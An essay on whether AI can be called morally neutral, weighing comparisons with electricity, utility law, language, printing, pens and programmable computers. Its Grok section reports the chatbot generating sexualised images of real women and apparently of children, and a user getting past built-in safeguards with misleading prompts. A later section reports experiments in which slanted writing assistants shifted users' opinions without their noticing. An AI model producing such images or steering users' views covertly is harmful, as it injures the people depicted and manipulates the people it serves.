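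Insull had a good commercial reason for this, and perhaps a fair one, since customers who help keep the plant busy cost less to serve. But the tariff, like the routes of the lines, still made some ways of living and working cheaper than others. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten American city homes had electricity but only about one in ten farms, because a mile of wire in the country reached so few customers. The dispute has returned with data centres. MacCarthy and Klaus, in *What the New Congress Needs to Do Now on AI Data Centers*, want binding rules to stop utilities from shifting the cost of new lines and power plants for data centres onto households and small businesses. These customers could also end up paying for plant that nobody needs if the boom ends.

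None of this means that current itself was better suited to trams than to other uses, or to townspeople than to anyone else. A farmer with a connection would have got the same electricity as a banker. Standards are a harder case, because the frequency of the supply is a physical property of the current as well as a human decision. American engineers used 25 cycles a second for heavy motors and 60 for lighting, since lamps flicker at low frequencies. A 25-cycle current is therefore itself better suited to some uses than others. But that difference doesn't seem to be a moral one, so it doesn't count against the neutrality of current.

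### McLuhan's electric light

Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, had a different objection. In *Understanding Media* (1964), he called electric light "a medium without a message" unless someone uses it to spell out a name or an advertisement. The light is the same whether it is used for surgery or for night baseball. This matches the defender's picture of electricity, but McLuhan located the "message" of a technology in the change of scale, pace or pattern that it brings into human affairs. Electric light made night work and night baseball ordinary, and it would have done so whichever of them people preferred.

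McLuhan directed this against David Sarnoff, head of the Radio Corporation of America, who had said on receiving an honorary degree that the products of science are neither good nor bad in themselves and that their value depends on how they are used. McLuhan parodied the claim by applying it to apple pie and the smallpox virus. By the same reasoning, he wrote, firearms are good if the bullets reach the right people.

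The smallpox example shows that Sarnoff's formula is too general. A virus harms people even if nobody uses it, so we can't excuse it by pointing to its users. Sarnoff could still be right about electricity, which, apart from shocks and fires, affects people only when someone uses it. McLuhan's better point is about the combined effect of many uses. Factory owners decide separately to install lamps, but together their decisions produce the night shift, which no single owner chose. Someone who judges electricity only use by use will miss that combined effect.

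Even so, the night shift depended on employers, wages and labour law as well as on lamps, and a country could have had the lamps and banned the shift. McLuhan shows that a technology can have large effects that don't depend on its content, but not that these effects make electric current morally better or worse. To show that, he would also have to appeal to institutions, and Hughes's evidence is about institutions too. On balance, current remains more or less neutral.

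The neutrality of electricity helps model suppliers less than they might hope. Altman's comparison likens intelligence to the current and OpenAI to the electricity company. Electricity suppliers were not neutral, because they made choices that we can assess morally without finding fault with electricity itself. Insull chose his tariffs, and London's authorities chose to keep their systems separate.

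### Economic reach and human control

People who compare AI with electricity often mean something other than innocence. Economists usually mean reach. In a 1995 paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined general-purpose technologies by three features: many sectors use them, they keep improving, and their improvement makes it more worthwhile for the sectors that use them to innovate. Their examples included steam engines, electric motors and semiconductors. The last feature has an exact form. Let π(*z*, *T*) be the return to a user industry when the shared technology has quality *z* and the industry's own technology has reached level *T*. Then, leaving prices aside,

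∂²π / ∂*z* ∂*T* > 0

so a better motor raises the gain from redesigning the factory. Kshirsagar gives the classic case, which he takes from the economic historian Paul David. Factories had run their machines from one central steam engine through belts. Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could lay out the floor differently, and eventually they built assembly lines.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg studied a market failure. The maker of the motor doesn't collect all the gains from redesigned factories, and the factories don't collect all the gains from better motors, so both may invest too little and too late. Their argument concerns the amount of innovation. It would apply equally to a technology that made every police force better at spying on dissidents, and such a technology could satisfy all three conditions. The paper doesn't claim that general-purpose technologies are morally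 neutral, and its definition doesn't imply that they are.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use the comparison with electricity differently in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were, as transformative technologies open to human direction. They expect its large economic effects to take decades, because inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to adopt them are separate steps that happen at different speeds. They also describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and reject the view that it is something like a separate species.

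Calling AI a tool in this sense doesn't absolve its makers of responsibility. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a future in which control rests mainly with people and organisations, including the companies that train models. They also expect AI's downsides to resemble those of earlier technologies under capitalism, such as inequality, and they stress the role of institutions in shaping AI's course. When they call AI "normal", they are making a claim about the pace of change and about who is in charge. If they are right about who is in charge, it is easier to hold somebody responsible.

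### The duty to serve

The law has long imposed special duties on suppliers of this kind. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) traces the principle that an essential business must treat similarly situated customers alike back to English innkeepers, whom courts held to a similar duty from at least the fourteenth century. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (Ramzanali, 2026), given to a Senate subcommittee, describes the company Samuel Morse set up in 1846 to sell telegraph service. The company promised in its bylaws to serve people in the order they came "without regard to sex, wealth, or station", with an exception for government messages in great public emergencies. In 1879 Connecticut extended its telegraph law to the new telephone by adding "or telephone" after each mention of the telegraph.

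The duty forbids only unjust discrimination. Ramzanali and Rajan would let model providers charge more for faster service, provided the tiers aren't used to favour some customers unfairly. Insull's low rates for street railways might pass this test if the railways cost less to serve, but a secret discount for his brother's firm wouldn't. The duty can also cover what customers attach to the network. Until 1968 AT&T fought to keep other companies' devices off its telephone lines. That year the Federal Communications Commission ruled in *Carterfone* that AT&T could not discriminate against them. Ramzanali credits the ruling with opening the way to answering machines, fax machines and modems.

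Part of electricity's reputation for treating everyone alike comes from law rather than physics. Kshirsagar makes a similar point about prices. Utilities charged by the kilowatt-hour and took no share of what a factory earned using the electricity, and regulators eventually standardised rates and limited how much prices could differ between classes of customer. He thinks AI providers face no comparable limit.

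Sitaraman, writing in October 2026, approaches the question of whether utility law would cover AI by asking which layers of AI deserve regulation and which of the law's tools suit each layer. He says lawmakers never had a mechanical test for a utility, and he looks instead for features that utilities tend to share. Besides being inputs to other activities, they tend to be services rather than goods, and something limits competition, such as the cost of duplicating a network or the difficulty of switching supplier. The layers come from an earlier article, *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, in which Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) distinguish chips, cloud computing (computing power that customers rent over a network), models and applications. They argue that various utility rules, including bans on discrimination and controls on rates, could apply to different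 layers.

Some layers fit Sitaraman's features better than others. Cloud computing fits well because it is a service, almost everything online uses it, and, according to the 2024 article, three firms dominate it. A hosted model is also a service that other businesses depend on. Downloadable weights fit less well because a freely copied file is more like a good than a service. Most applications fit worst because they are what customers ultimately want and many firms compete to make them.

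Ramzanali and Rajan focus on hosted models. Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose programming assistant ran on Anthropic's model Claude. In mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic gave the start-up less than five days' notice that it would lose direct access to Claude. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic also sold its own programming assistant. It is unremarkable for an ordinary business to refuse to supply a rival, but an electricity company that disconnected a factory because a competing utility was about to buy it would be breaking the most basic rule it operates under.

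Unequal service can also be hard to detect. Anyone with a cheap voltmeter can check the supply at a socket. But according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), outsiders can't easily see whose requests a model provider serves first or where a customer stands in the queue, and the provider can attribute differences in service to limited capacity, safety or the prevention of abuse. Such explanations will often be true, which makes it harder to prove when they are false.

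In these proposals, "neutrality" means treating customers evenly. A supplier could do this and still sell something harmful. But even treatment affects whether a supplier can disclaim responsibility by comparing itself to an electric utility. We don't blame a utility for powering a burglar's drill partly because it isn't entitled to choose between customers. A supplier that picks its customers for its own reasons can't use that excuse for the ones it keeps. To use it, the supplier would have to accept a utility's duty to serve.

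A duty to serve everyone can't be the only reason we excuse a supplier for what its customers do. A hardware shop can turn away anyone it dislikes, yet we don't blame it for a murder committed with one of its hammers, because it didn't know what the hammer was for. An electricity utility has the same excuse. The supplier of a hosted model, however, receives the customer's request in words, and Kshirsagar points out that AI infrastructure companies can see from usage and the types of query which applications succeed. The supplier might promise not to look, and some business contracts presumably come close to that. But a company that studies its customers' requests to improve its own products can't claim that it had no means of knowing what they were asking for.

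Nor would accepting the duty restore the whole of a utility's innocence. Ramzanali and Rajan's rule has exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates risks of fraud or to security. These are sensible exceptions, since nobody wants a law that entitles a fraudster to service. To apply them, though, a supplier must find out something about what people are doing, which an electricity company seldom has to do before it sends the current. A model supplier under such a rule would have to serve nearly everyone and would remain answerable for how well it spotted the rest. (How evenly models treat the requests they do receive is a further problem.)

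Altman's claims strengthen the case for a duty to serve. *Access to Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) describes how access to a technology often begins as a privilege and becomes a right once people can't take a meaningful part in society without it, and examines whether generative AI is on this path. Anyone who tells governments that refusing AI would be like refusing electricity implies that AI is on this path or soon will be.

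### Computing power and trained models

Electricity may be a better comparison for computing power than for foundation models. Companies sell computing power by the hour, much as utilities sell current by the kilowatt-hour, and the customer decides what to run on it. Kshirsagar writes that when Netflix or Uber rented Amazon's servers, they used them as a commodity to run their own code. A business that builds on a hosted model also gets the reasoning and the writing from the supplier, which he calls "renting cognition".

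| | Mains current | Rented computing power | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works the same whatever the purpose | yes | very nearly | not necessarily |
| User's input fixes the result | yes | yes, through the customer's own program | only in part |
| Does nothing unprompted | yes, apart from shocks and fires | runs what the customer starts | mostly in chat, less clearly as an agent |
| Supplier has no control after delivery | no, but the control is coarse | no, but the control is coarse | no, and the control can be fine |

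Electricity, computing power and foundation models differ in what changes when a user switches supplier. A fridge runs as before on electricity from a new supplier. The same program gives the same result on another supplier's similar chips, apart from differences in speed and sometimes in the last decimal places. But someone who switched from model A to model B before asking about her job would get different answers.

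Altman's comparison with metered electricity obscures this difference. A kilowatt-hour is a quantity of what the customer wants. Pricing by the token is more like pricing books by the page, because a token count measures only how much text went in and came out. Two models can use the same number of tokens and give opposite advice.

Models resemble electricity in one respect when their developer releases the weights for download. Many companies can then run the same model, and a customer can switch between them and expect much the same answers, provided the companies run it in the same way and add no instructions of their own. These hosts compete on price, speed and reliability, as electricity companies do. The hosts are interchangeable, but the weights still come from one developer, and every host passes on the defaults that the developer trained into them.

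Like Insull, the companies that rent out computing power do not have a clean record. Ramzanali and Rajan report a Federal Trade Commission finding that one large cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for scarce chips in order to supply a model developer it had partnered with. The chips could have served either customer, and the cloud company decided who got them. In a 2025 talk, *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali argued that the cloud layer raises more immediate economic concerns than the chips and content that dominate public debate, and that the established remedies for utilities would suit it.

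*Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) describes a proposed charter system that would let a company own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. The proposal, which is a framework and not yet a bill, is meant to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. If such a rule passed, the infrastructure company could be compared to an electricity supplier in most respects. The model company would still be selling answers, so it would need a different argument for its neutrality.

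## Language, printing and the pen as models of neutral expression

A company that sells a model's answers is selling words, so its defenders can compare the model to language, the printing press and the pen. Honest people and swindlers have used all three, and nobody blames English for a lie told in English. This comparison is closer than the one with electricity because language and print, like a model's answers, carry content, while electric current doesn't.

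### Large models as cultural technologies

The best-known academic version of this comparison is *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in Science in 2025 by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They argue that a model lets people draw on information that others have accumulated, as writing, print and libraries do, and that it compresses this information, as a market does. A price reduces the circumstances of countless buyers and producers to one number and loses most of the detail. A model compresses an enormous body of text, and people can then perform operations on the result, such as turning ornate prose into plain prose. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and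 with the workers who rated the model's answers.

*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) compares models to libraries and languages on the one hand, and to markets and bureaucracies on the other. It mainly argues against the idea that models are developing into self-motivated agents, which is a separate question from whether they are neutral.

A defender of neutrality could use this picture to argue that if the content of an answer comes from humanity at large, the developer seems to do little more than a librarian who fetches a book. Farrell and his co-authors don't draw that conclusion, and several of their examples count against it. They write that the categories used by bureaucracies and markets "often embed oppressive assumptions". They also note that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few variables and paid little attention to housing, where instability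 built up until the crisis of 2008. The banks' summary could do harm without being misused, because of what it left out.

They expect something similar from models. Training rewards a model for matching the training text on average, so it tends to be most accurate about common situations and least accurate about rare ones, which may make culture more uniform. They add that societies tempered the effects of print with editors, peer review and libel law, which took sustained effort. Anyone who accepts their comparison is therefore comparing models to a technology whose producers were held to account. They also hold that cultural technologies have markedly different effects from steam or electricity, so a supplier can't easily rely on both their view and Altman's comparison.

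### A medium in which any character can speak

Another argument likens models even more closely to language. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a base model combined with a sampling procedure as a simulator, and the characters in its text as simulacra. The sampling procedure draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The text is likely to continue in the voice of whichever character it already suggests, such as a patient nurse in a conversation or a con man writing a letter.

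They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model that says it has thought of an object hasn't fixed on one. If the guesser gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point, the model may name a different object each time, always one consistent with its earlier replies. The answers come from a range of possible players rather than a single one, and that range narrows as the conversation goes on.

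*Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) takes the idea further and holds that all possible characters already exist in the model, so a prompt merely leads it to favour some of them. On this view, the model seems much like a language. English has the words for a saint's prayer and a blackmailer's note, and we don't attribute either to English. One could likewise say that a base model holds none of its characters' opinions, and that whoever writes the prompt chooses which character speaks.

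Shanahan and his co-authors don't call models neutral either. They grant that a base model can play disagreeable characters because its training text covers good and bad human behaviour. But they say that once role play has real effects, through the user or a tool such as email, the distinction between pretending to act and acting starts to look "a little moot". For example, a threat that a model writes in character frightens the person who receives it as much as a sincere one would.

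The role-play view has another difficulty as a defence. According to the 2024 paper, a model without such a prompt selects its characters more or less at random, but training still sets the odds of each character appearing. If an unprompted model produces a confident middle-aged columnist far more often than a hesitant teenager, the user didn't choose the columnist. Those odds are part of the model's default behaviour, as distinct from the range of characters it can produce.

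### A language and an utterance

Linguists have long distinguished a language from what people say in it. "The moon landings happened" and "The moon landings were faked" are equally part of English. A reader can learn from a grammar and a dictionary how to form both sentences, but not which one to say.

Unlike a language, a model makes some sentences more likely than others in reply to a given input, and the sampling procedure then selects one. A user who asks whether the landings happened may be told that they did, that they didn't, or something in between. English can express all of these answers but has no default, because a speaker has to choose what to say. A model would have a default even if it could express everything that English can.

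The developer of a model influences which sentences its users read, even if the model asserts none of them. A defender of neutrality may answer that producing a sentence isn't the same as asserting it, since a parrot that squawks "Fire!" asserts nothing. Perhaps a model doesn't either, as it is unclear whether a model can vouch for anything. That would affect whether we can call the model a liar, but it would leave the developer's position much the same.

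A phrasebook shows the same thing on a small scale. All its sentences come from a language, but somebody chose them. In a Monty Python sketch from 1970, a phrasebook translates a Hungarian's innocent requests into indecent English ones, and the publisher ends up in court. The joke makes sense because the publisher can be held responsible for those sentences in a way the English language can't.

English also has no maker. Hundreds of millions of speakers have shaped it, mostly without meaning to, and no company can issue a revised version overnight. Esperanto is a better test because it does have a maker. L. L. Zamenhof published it in 1887, hoping that a common language would reduce hostility between peoples, so on Kroes and van de Poel's account it may embody a value. Yet during the Cold War the US Army taught Esperanto to soldiers who played the enemy in training exercises. Zamenhof had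 designed the vocabulary and grammar, but he had no control over what the soldiers said. A foundation model's developer also influences the sentences the model produces, and this is a bigger difference from English than the fact that the model has a maker.

One objection is that languages aren't neutral because they slant their speakers' thought, and there is some evidence for this. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and in 2007 Jonathan Winawer and colleagues found that Russian speakers told two blues apart a little faster when the shades had different names. English speakers showed no such advantage. But this is a small effect on a perceptual task, and Russian speakers still disagree with one another about politics, religion and whether to leave their jobs. If languages did have large effects on such opinions, they would be a poor example of a neutral medium, but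 that wouldn't make models any more neutral.

### Press builder, printer, publisher or author

The comparison with printing separates several jobs that the comparison with language does not. Four people might have contributed to a libellous pamphlet in 1700: a joiner who built the press, a printer who ran it, a publisher who decided to issue the pamphlet, and an author who wrote it. The joiner had the best excuse, since he never saw the text. Anyone who says that an AI developer merely supplies a press is comparing the developer to the joiner.

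The comparison with a printing press maker fits a chip maker quite well, but it fits a model developer badly, even one that releases its weights and never learns what happens to them. This is because a press contains no text when it leaves the workshop, while a model's weights already determine how likely each sentence is to follow a given request.

The company behind a hosted model looks more like a printer, because it runs the machine for every order, but a printer's job is to reproduce a finished text. In 1631 the king's printers in London issued a Bible that left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery, and the authorities fined them £300. The printers were at fault because they had departed from an existing, correct text. A chatbot's user submits a request and the model generates the reply, so the company can't defend itself by saying that it faithfully reproduced someone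 else's words.

A publisher has policies about what to publish and often a house style. The written guidelines that developers use in post-training resemble these. But a publisher can read a manuscript before publishing it, whereas no employee reads a typical answer before the user does. A publisher that issued millions of pamphlets a day without reading them would still bear some blame for their contents, but the fault would usually lie in its policies and checks rather than in a decision about a particular pamphlet.

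The author's role is the hardest to assign. A user who asks for a wedding speech is like a patron who commissions a poem, and may deserve credit for the idea or blame for a cruel one. The developer didn't write the speech either. Farrell and his co-authors would divide the authorship among everyone whose speeches went into the training text, but none of those people chose these words for this couple. The law can still assign the content to someone. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, as the law firm Katten explains, AI-generated content that a user shares on a social network counts as the user's content, just as if a person had made it. That rule determines how a regulator treats the post, but not who wrote it in the ordinary sense.

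So the developer of a hosted model runs the machine, as a printer does, and sets some of the policy, as a publisher does. It also influences the wording in a way that neither of them does. None of the four jobs fully matches this role, and the joiner's, which would give the developer the best excuse, is the least like it.

### Did the press have effects of its own?

Historians have argued about how much of print's influence came from the press itself. Elizabeth Eisenstein, in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), attributed much of it to the press. Scribes introduced new errors whenever they copied a book, but printers could issue hundreds of nearly identical copies and correct mistakes in the next edition. Astronomers in distant cities could therefore compare their observations with the same tables. Eisenstein called this fixity and thought it helped make modern science possible.

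Adrian Johns replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that fixity wasn't a property of the press. Early printed books varied from copy to copy, pirates issued unauthorised editions, and readers had good reason to wonder whether a book contained what its author had written. Print became trustworthy, he argued, because people worked to make it so. London's booksellers and printers, for instance, kept a register of who had the right to print what and policed one another's conduct. Eisenstein and Johns debated this in the American Historical Review in 2002, and Eisenstein still held that Johns had underrated what the technology changed.

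Gutenberg's workshop printed indulgences, the certificates by which the Church remitted punishment for sins, and sixty years later other presses spread Luther's attack on them. The press was neutral in that it could print either side, and neither Eisenstein's argument nor Johns's depends on it favouring one doctrine. On Eisenstein's account, the press still changed the world whichever side used it, as McLuhan said of electric light, while Johns's account gives much of the credit and blame to the people who ran the trade.

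Johns's account is more awkward for a developer that wants to be compared to a press builder. People other than press builders, including booksellers, did most of the work of making books reliable. A model's developer does much of this work itself, because training affects how often the model makes errors and whether its answers express uncertainty. The developer is therefore answerable for reliability, as the booksellers were.

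### Grok and the pen

A dispute in January 2026 tested the comparison with the pen. It involved Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI makes and has built into his social network, X. In August 2025, according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026), xAI introduced a "spicy" mode that could generate photorealistic nudity. In late December it launched an image-editing feature, with a button that appeared on pictures posted to X. Users could also reply to someone else's photograph, mention Grok and say what they wanted changed. Many asked it to undress the person in the picture, usually a woman and sometimes a child.

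Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026) and Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM* (2026) report that an X user called DogeDesigner defended Grok by saying that blaming it for such images was like blaming a pen for what somebody writes with it. Musk replied that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", but did not use the pen comparison himself. X's safety account repeated the warning on 3 January and, Ars Technica noted, offered no apology and announced no fix.

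Tom's Guide's *I'm not aware of it* covers a fuller statement Musk made in mid-January. He said he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok. He stressed that Grok generates images only when users ask, and added that it refuses to produce anything illegal.

AI Forensics, a research group, examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week of 25 December to 1 January. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that more than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Of these people, 81 per cent appeared to be women, and 2 per cent of the images showed someone who seemed to be 18 or younger. AI Forensics used another AI model, Google's Gemini, to estimate ages, so the last figure is rough.

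The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or more than 11,000 an hour. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Salvaggio (2026), who argues that Musk is culpable, cites a lower figure of about 6,700 an hour from an analysis made before the period ended. The estimates may differ because they cover different days and use different definitions, but people using pens or photo-editing software could not have come close to even the lower rate.

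xAI then changed the system. CNA's *Dutch court orders xAI, Grok not to create, distribute non-consensual sex images* describes measures to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing, and a restriction of image creation to paying subscribers. IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non-consensual nudes* (2026) adds that xAI blocked images of people in revealing clothing in places where they are illegal. The changes didn't fully work. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still complying with some requests after being told that the people pictured had not consented. On 9 March, the day xAI categorically denied that the problem persisted, the Dutch organisation Offlimits used one uploaded photograph to generate a sexualised video of a real person.

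### What the image generator lacked

Musk remarked that Grok acts only on request. In that respect it is much like a pen, since it had no intention of undressing anyone. The comparison also rightly implies that the users who asked for these images did something wrong.

It is less clear that the user determined the image. The user supplied a photograph and a few words, and the model supplied a body with matching lighting and skin tone. A pen can't do this for someone who can't draw. A defender of the comparison will say, with some justification, that the user still made the morally important choice, to undress this particular woman. If all that mattered were who chose to do wrong, the pen comparison might hold.

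It fails on content-blindness, as Musk's own statement shows. A pen works the same way whatever its user writes, but a system that refuses illegal requests treats some purposes differently from others, so its maker must have some means of telling them apart, however unreliable. In July xAI sued a user in South Carolina over images of child abuse. According to Quartz (2026), the company accused him of using "misleading prompts" to get around "built-in safeguards". The accusation may well be true, but it depends on the system having safeguards, which a pen lacks.

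Those safeguards also reflect choices. In November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and X. Le Fil IA's *Des États américains poursuivent SpaceX en justice à propos des deepfakes* (2026), which summarises a report in Wired, says the complaints quote safety instructions that told Grok to presume good faith and said that "teenage" and "girl" need not imply a minor. If the quotation is accurate, someone at the company decided how Grok should handle borderline requests. According to Playtech's *Companiile lui Elon Musk, date în judecată din cauza imaginilor sexuale*, the company responds that the people responsible deliberately broke its rules and tried to evade its protections.

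The most important property of a pen that Grok lacks is separation from its maker. A pen manufacturer who learns that a customer is writing threats can't alter the pen. xAI changed what Grok would do for all users within weeks, and it had earlier chosen to offer the spicy mode and to put an edit button on other people's photographs. Grok also posted many of the results as public replies, so Musk's companies acted as printer and distributor as well as toolmaker.

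The Amsterdam District Court reasoned along these lines on 26 March. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the court rejected xAI's argument that liability lay with the users who write the prompts. The court held that xAI was the right party to prevent the images because it controlled Grok's functions, whether or not the users were also liable. It also noted that xAI had argued both that Grok could no longer generate images of child abuse and that nobody could guarantee this. The court imposed a penalty of €100,000 a day on each defendant that failed to comply. The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* reports that the penalty is capped at €10 million.

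Most of the other cases remain open. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its case on 12 January, narrowed it in October to X's duties on illegal content and has reached no finding on them, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom can't investigate the separate Grok app for producing illegal images because the Act doesn't cover that form of generation. In France, Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that investigating judges took over a wider inquiry into X in May, after Musk had failed to appear for questioning. The claims by Virginia and Oregon are undecided.

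The European Commission opened proceedings against X in January and had announced no outcome by early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, points out that none of the three annual reports X had published on the risks of its service mentioned Grok. Legislators have meanwhile targeted the tools themselves, and an EU ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent took effect in the first week of December. Minnesota has had a similar ban since August, with fines for the companies behind such tools. Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026) reports that the Minnesota ban stays in force while xAI challenges it in court.

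### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

Grok's users mostly knew what they wanted before they typed, but people who write with an AI assistant often don't, which raises a different problem for the pen comparison. The assistant suggests how a sentence might continue, and the writer accepts, edits or ignores the suggestion. If the suggestions favor one view, they might change what the writer says or even thinks.

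Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether a writing assistant's slant affects the opinions people express and the opinions they hold. They asked 1,506 people in an online experiment to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant configured to argue that it is good, some with one configured to argue that it is bad, and a control group wrote without suggestions. Participants then answered a survey about their own attitudes to social media, and 500 independent judges assessed the opinions in the posts.

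The assistant moved both the participants' posts and the views they stated in the survey towards its side. Saving effort could explain the change in the posts, since people may accept ready-made sentences they disagree with, but it would not explain the change in the survey answers.

The experiment covered only one topic, on which many people probably have no firm opinion. Participants took the survey right after writing, so the shift may have faded by the next day. The researchers also slanted the assistant deliberately, so the result shows what a slanted assistant can do but doesn't show how slanted commercial ones are.

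Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed it up with two more experiments, described in a 2024 preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*. The experiments had 2,582 participants in all, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. Participants wrote about contested public issues with slanted suggestions from an AI assistant, and their attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Most didn't notice that the suggestions were biased or that they had been influenced. The arguments in the suggestions didn't fully account for the shift, so something about writing with the assistant seems to have added to it.

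The researchers also warned some participants about the possible bias before the writing task and others after it, but neither warning reduced the effect. This counts against the modest defence of neutrality, that a slant does little harm as long as users know about it and can override it. The warned participants' opinions still shifted, even though they could have ignored every suggestion.

User determination requires that the writer supply the opinion and the instrument record it. A pen meets this condition because it supplies no words. The assistants in these experiments supplied part of the opinion, which the writers then reported as their own in the survey.

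## The programmable computer as a model of a machine with no purpose of its own

Like a pen, a programmable computer comes with none of the content it will be used to produce, but unlike a pen, it can do work, such as printing a thousand pages that nobody has read. This makes it a better comparison for a foundation model than a pen or a socket. It also suits the argument from generality, because mathematicians can define a computer's generality exactly.

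### Turing's universal machine

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works on a paper tape. Each square of the tape is blank or holds one symbol, and the machine looks at one square at a time. It is always in one of a finite number of states, and a table of rules fixes what it does next. Each rule has the form

f(*q*, *s*) = (*s*′, *q*′, *D*)

which means that in state *q*, looking at symbol *s*, the machine writes *s*′ in its place, changes to state *q*′ and moves one square in direction *D*, left or right.

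A machine needs only two rules to add one to a number written as a row of strokes. It starts at the leftmost stroke and moves right whenever it finds a stroke. When it finds a blank, it writes a stroke and stops, so three strokes become four. This machine can do nothing else, and a different task needs a different table of rules.

But a table of rules is only a finite list of symbols, so someone can write it on a tape. Turing designed a single machine, *U*, that carries out whatever table it finds there:

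1. *U* finds the state and the symbol that the imitated machine has reached.
2. It looks up the matching rule in the description on its tape.
3. It makes the change that the rule prescribes and records the new state and position.
4. It repeats these steps until the description calls for a stop.

Given the description ⟨*T*⟩ of any machine *T* and any input *x*, a universal machine *U* does what *T* would do with *x*, so *U*(⟨*T*⟩, *x*) = *T*(*x*). A universal machine can be very small. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods published one in 2009 with 15 states and two symbols, so its table has 30 entries, one of which is "halt". According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly everyone accepts although nobody can strictly prove it, Turing machines can carry out any mechanical procedure. An actual computer is in effect a universal machine with a limited tape.

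The universal machine *U* has the same instruction table whether its tape describes a payroll calculation or the path of a missile. Any difference between the two results comes from the description and the data on the tape. The user of a universal machine therefore determines the result completely.

### Moor and Weizenbaum

In his 1985 essay *What Is Computer Ethics?*, the philosopher James Moor asked what this generality meant for ethics. He called computers "logically malleable", meaning that people can shape them to do any activity they can describe in terms of inputs, outputs and connecting logical operations. He called the computer "the nearest thing we have to a universal tool". He also denied that computers are essentially calculators. Their states can stand for anything, so working with numbers is no more their proper use than any other.

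Moor concluded that computers would create ethical problems for which nobody had rules or even clear concepts, because such a malleable machine would spread everywhere and change the activities it entered. In the American presidential election of 1984, television networks used computers to project the winner while people in over half the states were still voting. Moor thought this changed the question from how efficiently computers count votes to what a fair election is. Brey (2000) agreed that computer ethics should produce policies for the use of computers, but added that the development of computer systems needs policies too.

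Joseph Weizenbaum, who taught at MIT and wrote ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist, denied that computers are neutral. In *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview with MIT's student newspaper, he described the defence that scientists only make "mere" tools, cannot know how others will use them, and so bear no responsibility. "Well, that is false," he said. He granted that a helicopter can be a gunship or rescue people from a mountain pass, and that in an "abstract ideal society" nobody could say which it would be. But in actual society, he thought it perfectly obvious that the military would adopt the computer. The first fully functioning American computer had calculated ballistic trajectories.

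Weizenbaum overstated his case when he claimed that every great technical achievement of the previous fifty years had served mainly military ends. That is hard to believe of the computer now that billions of people carry one in their pockets. But his argument requires only the weaker claim that inventors can often tell who is waiting to buy, which is enough to cast doubt on the premise that they can't foresee what their general-purpose inventions will be for.

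Weizenbaum also called the computer "a fundamentally conservative force". He had helped design a computer system for the Bank of America when the number of cheques was growing too fast for existing methods, and he suggested that without computers the banks might have had to decentralise. His 1976 book makes the same claim about American institutions generally: the computer arrived "just in time" to save structures that might otherwise have changed or collapsed (quoted in Academic Loitering's *computer power conserves power*, 2021). Nobody can check what the banks would have done, and they might have hired more clerks. Even if Weizenbaum was right, the machine could still be equally open to any use, even though its arrival helped large organisations that could afford it. As with electricity, his evidence counts more against the people and institutions around the machine than against the machine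 itself.

### Karpathy's new kind of computer

Andrej Karpathy, who has worked at OpenAI and led AI at Tesla, likened language models to utilities, chip plants and operating systems in his AI Startup School keynote, *Software Is Changing (Again)* (2025). In his notes on the talk, which Lifeboat reposted, he describes them as a new kind of computer that people program in English.

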